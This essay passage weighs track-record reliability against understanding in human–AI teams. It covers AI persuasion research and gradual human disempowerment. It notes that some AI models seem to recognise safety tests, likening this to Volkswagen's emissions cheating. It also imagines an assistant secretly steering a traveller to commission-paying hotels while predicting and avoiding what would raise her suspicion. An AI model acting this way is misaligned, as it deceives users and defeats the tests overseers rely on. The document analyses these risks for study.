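The same test applies to a human–AI team. A patient can accept a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI if the two together are reliable. Ferrario and colleagues treat synergy, which they call complementarity, as one sign of reliability, because it suggests that either would have done worse alone. But a team can be reliable without synergy. If an AI never made a mistake, a doctor who accepted all its answers would always be right but couldn't improve on it. A team can also have synergy without being reliable. If a doctor is right 50% of the time, an AI 52% and the two together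 55%, the team does better than either alone but is still too unreliable to diagnose patients. So on this view, the finding that teams usually do worse than their better member is no reason to reject what they produce.

Reliabilism still requires some understanding. Ferrario and colleagues' signs of reliability include teaching users how the system fails and telling them about updates, so that their expectations match what the system does. A radiologist needs this knowledge of the error boundary even if she has no idea how the system arrived at its reading of a particular X-ray.

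### Where a record runs out

A good record takes many cases to build. If an AI makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred tests without an error put the rate below 1%, but it would take three million to show that it is below one in a million. That many tests may be feasible for X-rays, but it isn't for advice on whether to go to war.

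A track record is also evidence only about cases like the ones in it. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 1% of adults and 30% of children. In a hospital where one patient in 50 is a child, it is right 98.4% of the time. A children's hospital that bought it because of that figure would find it right only 70% of the time. Similarly, a drug trial on adults may not show what the drug does to children, and the usual remedy is another trial.

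A trial is less informative if the thing being tested can react to the trial. Metformin can't detect that it is in a trial, but some AI models seem to represent a safety test as fake. Volkswagen misled regulators in a similar way by selling diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The cars' excellent test results were therefore a poor guide to their emissions on the road. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, without reading the software. A better test may therefore be enough to catch a system that reacts to tests, provided the system can't tell that test from normal use. This will be harder to arrange for an AI that is good at recognising tests.

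People may also need to adapt an answer to new circumstances. Chen and colleagues describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that understanding something ultimately means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. One of their two programs for predicting how far an object falls uses a table of past observations, and the other uses Newton's law. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the table would be useless, but someone who knows the law only has to change one number. Someone who doesn't know it could ask an AI for the Moon figures, but she would need to know whether the AI was using a law or a table, and she couldn't learn that from its record on Earth.

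Partial understanding is often enough to avoid harm. Even without a complete theory of metformin, doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they avoid giving it to patients with severe kidney disease.

People also need reasons if they want to contest a decision. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95% of applicants. That may satisfy the bank, but a refused applicant wants to know whether she is one of the other 5%. If the model refused her because of a debt she has already repaid, she can easily prove the mistake, but only if someone tells her the reason. She doesn't need to understand the rest of the model.

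The case for reliability is strongest for work that repeats under stable conditions, where errors soon come to light and no single error is a disaster. Weather forecasting and reading routine X-rays mostly fit this description. A hospital that replaced an accurate system with a less accurate one its doctors could understand would misdiagnose more patients, and would need a good reason to accept that. The case for understanding is strongest where there is no useful track record, as with the first response to a new disease, or where people have a right to dispute the result. It is also strong for systems that may behave differently when tested than in normal use. But the person who needs to understand such a system may be a regulator or an engineer, whose work most users could reasonably rely on.

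### Knowing what someone wants

Whether or not a task requires understanding, having it doesn't guarantee a good result, because a shared picture of the world is different from a shared aim. Two chess players can agree about every feature of a position and predict each other's replies while each tries to beat the other. Similarly, the assistant in the maze that worked out which gem a player wanted could use that inference to hand her the key or to take the gem first.

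To meet Collins and colleagues' first condition for a thought partner, a system has to know a person's goals, limits and false beliefs. Both a good teacher and a con artist need this knowledge, so having it does not by itself make a system beneficial. Whether a system uses it to help or exploit people matters more if AI systems come to know their users much better than users know the systems, as Horvitz and West fear.

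A large study of persuasion gives some idea of what an AI can do to people who don't understand it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

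The human persuaders included 87 people who had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed listeners' minds more:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
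| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

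Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's persuasive advantage over the debaters to the quantity of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers didn't test how well the AI modelled its listeners, but human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

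In the study, nobody told listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and they were very poor at recognizing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Knowing the subject may have helped a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

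Persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation. A listener who changes her mind because of true and relevant facts has gained something, and some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid strangers typing to each other, so an AI might have less of an advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

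### Noticing that aims differ

Two partners can understand each other and still have different aims, but mutual understanding could help a person notice the difference. Suppose a traveller wants a cheap hotel near the station, and there is a 10% chance that her AI assistant is steering her towards hotels that pay it a commission. It recommends an expensive hotel by the airport. A steering assistant would do this half the time, and she knows the city well enough to tell that an honest one would do it only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is steering her rises to 53%. A second such recommendation raises it to 92%.

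Another traveller doesn't know the city, and as far as she can tell an honest assistant might recommend that hotel 40% of the time. Her suspicion rises from 10% to only 12% after the first recommendation and 15% after the second. She has seen the same behaviour but knows too little about what good advice would look like.

This protection is weaker against an assistant that models its user well, because it can predict which recommendations would make her suspicious and avoid them. She would perhaps lose less money per booking, but she would be less likely to notice the loss. Knowing that her partner is a machine may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

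No published experiment seems to have tested whether mutual understanding exposes differences in aims. Researchers could give an assistant a hidden commission, teach half its users how such assistants usually choose and what a good choice looks like, and count how many in each group notice.

### Losing influence one useful step at a time

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to humanity as a whole, even if each AI system follows its instructions.

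Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI took over most of the work, firms and governments would need people less, and deliberate steering would also weaken, since a strike achieves little if machines can do the job. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

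No one has to want this outcome, because each step looks useful. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers may beat one that waits for a manager to approve every choice. A government that automates its offices may get faster service and less petty corruption. A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, people come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

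To see how this could add up, suppose a city hands 20 tasks to AI, one after another. In this invented example, each handover makes services 3% better and cuts the city's chance of being able to take its tasks back, if it ever has to, by 5%. After all 20, services are 81% better and the chance of recovery has fallen to 36% of what it was. A council that judged each handover only by its effect on services would approve every one. It might still approve them all if it considered the total, but it would then be deciding about control as well as services.

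*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, suggests that human–AI teams could be an early stage of this process. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who have AI assistants. These teams' work could outcompete what people produce alone if it is cheaper or better, even if it departs from human values. Economic and cultural work could then drift away from what people value while people nominally still do it.

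### The part played by lost understanding

Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways AI could leave people with less understanding. Markets run by AI might become too fast and complex for people to regulate. A citizen can question a human official, but may need more AI to review an automated decision. Laws drafted by and for machines could become unreadable without an AI to interpret them. Companies and individuals also have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over, so fewer people would be able to do the work later.

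*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the loss of skill a more central place. It describes a chain in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a delay to be avoided and delegate more, people's abilities decline, and eventually nobody can contest the decisions. The experiments on deskilling give some evidence that delegation weakens people's abilities, at least for individuals over short periods, but no evidence that whole societies lose the ability to contest decisions.

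Even in this argument, however, people mainly lose leverage rather than understanding. Citizens of an oil state may know exactly where the money goes and still be unable to redirect it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it. Understanding matters most for regaining it. For example, if voters decide to return the electricity grid to human control, the decision will achieve little unless some people still know how to run the grid.

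### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could tax whatever AI earned. On this view, the economic argument leads to extreme inequality among humans, with a few of them still in charge. The post guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what people intend, are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

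The author also thinks that leaders would see the danger coming, because truthful AI advisers would warn them, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But leaders would have to distinguish a truthful adviser from one that tells them what they would have believed without it, which is the problem of the two reporters from the previous section. They would also have to want the truth. When making the strongest case against this view, the author imagines that most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger.

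The post's boldest point is that handing decisions over to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-meaning AI might govern better. This applies the metformin argument to a whole society, where it is weaker. A town could try automated administration for a few years and go back if it didn't like the results, but no trial could show in advance what would happen once a country had handed over its police, courts and army and couldn't easily take them back.

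One proposed safeguard is to give everyone a personal AI to represent their interests. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would help a little but wouldn't solve gradual disempowerment, because states and corporations also pursue goals. If they have AI representatives too, and can pay for far more computation, a citizen's representative could be faithful to her and still lose most of its arguments.

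In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them. He expects conflict, reversals and different paths in different countries. Some of the upheaval could come before the technology does, because people will act on what they expect AI to become.

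History gives him some support. The British monarch still signs every law but hasn't refused one since 1708, so the form of this power has outlasted its use. But people noticed the monarchy losing power, since by 1708 Parliament had fought one king in a civil war and driven another into exile.

Opposition works best while people still have something to withhold, such as their labour, taxes or obedience. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when companies and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about later stages, when an automated police force might be able to predict and prevent a protest. If both are right, a great deal depends on whether people notice the change while they can still oppose it effectively.

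Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking people's loss of influence to AI with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that people create. These would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. To test that, a hospital or a ministry could switch off an AI system for a day, with precautions, and see which of its tasks the staff could still do.
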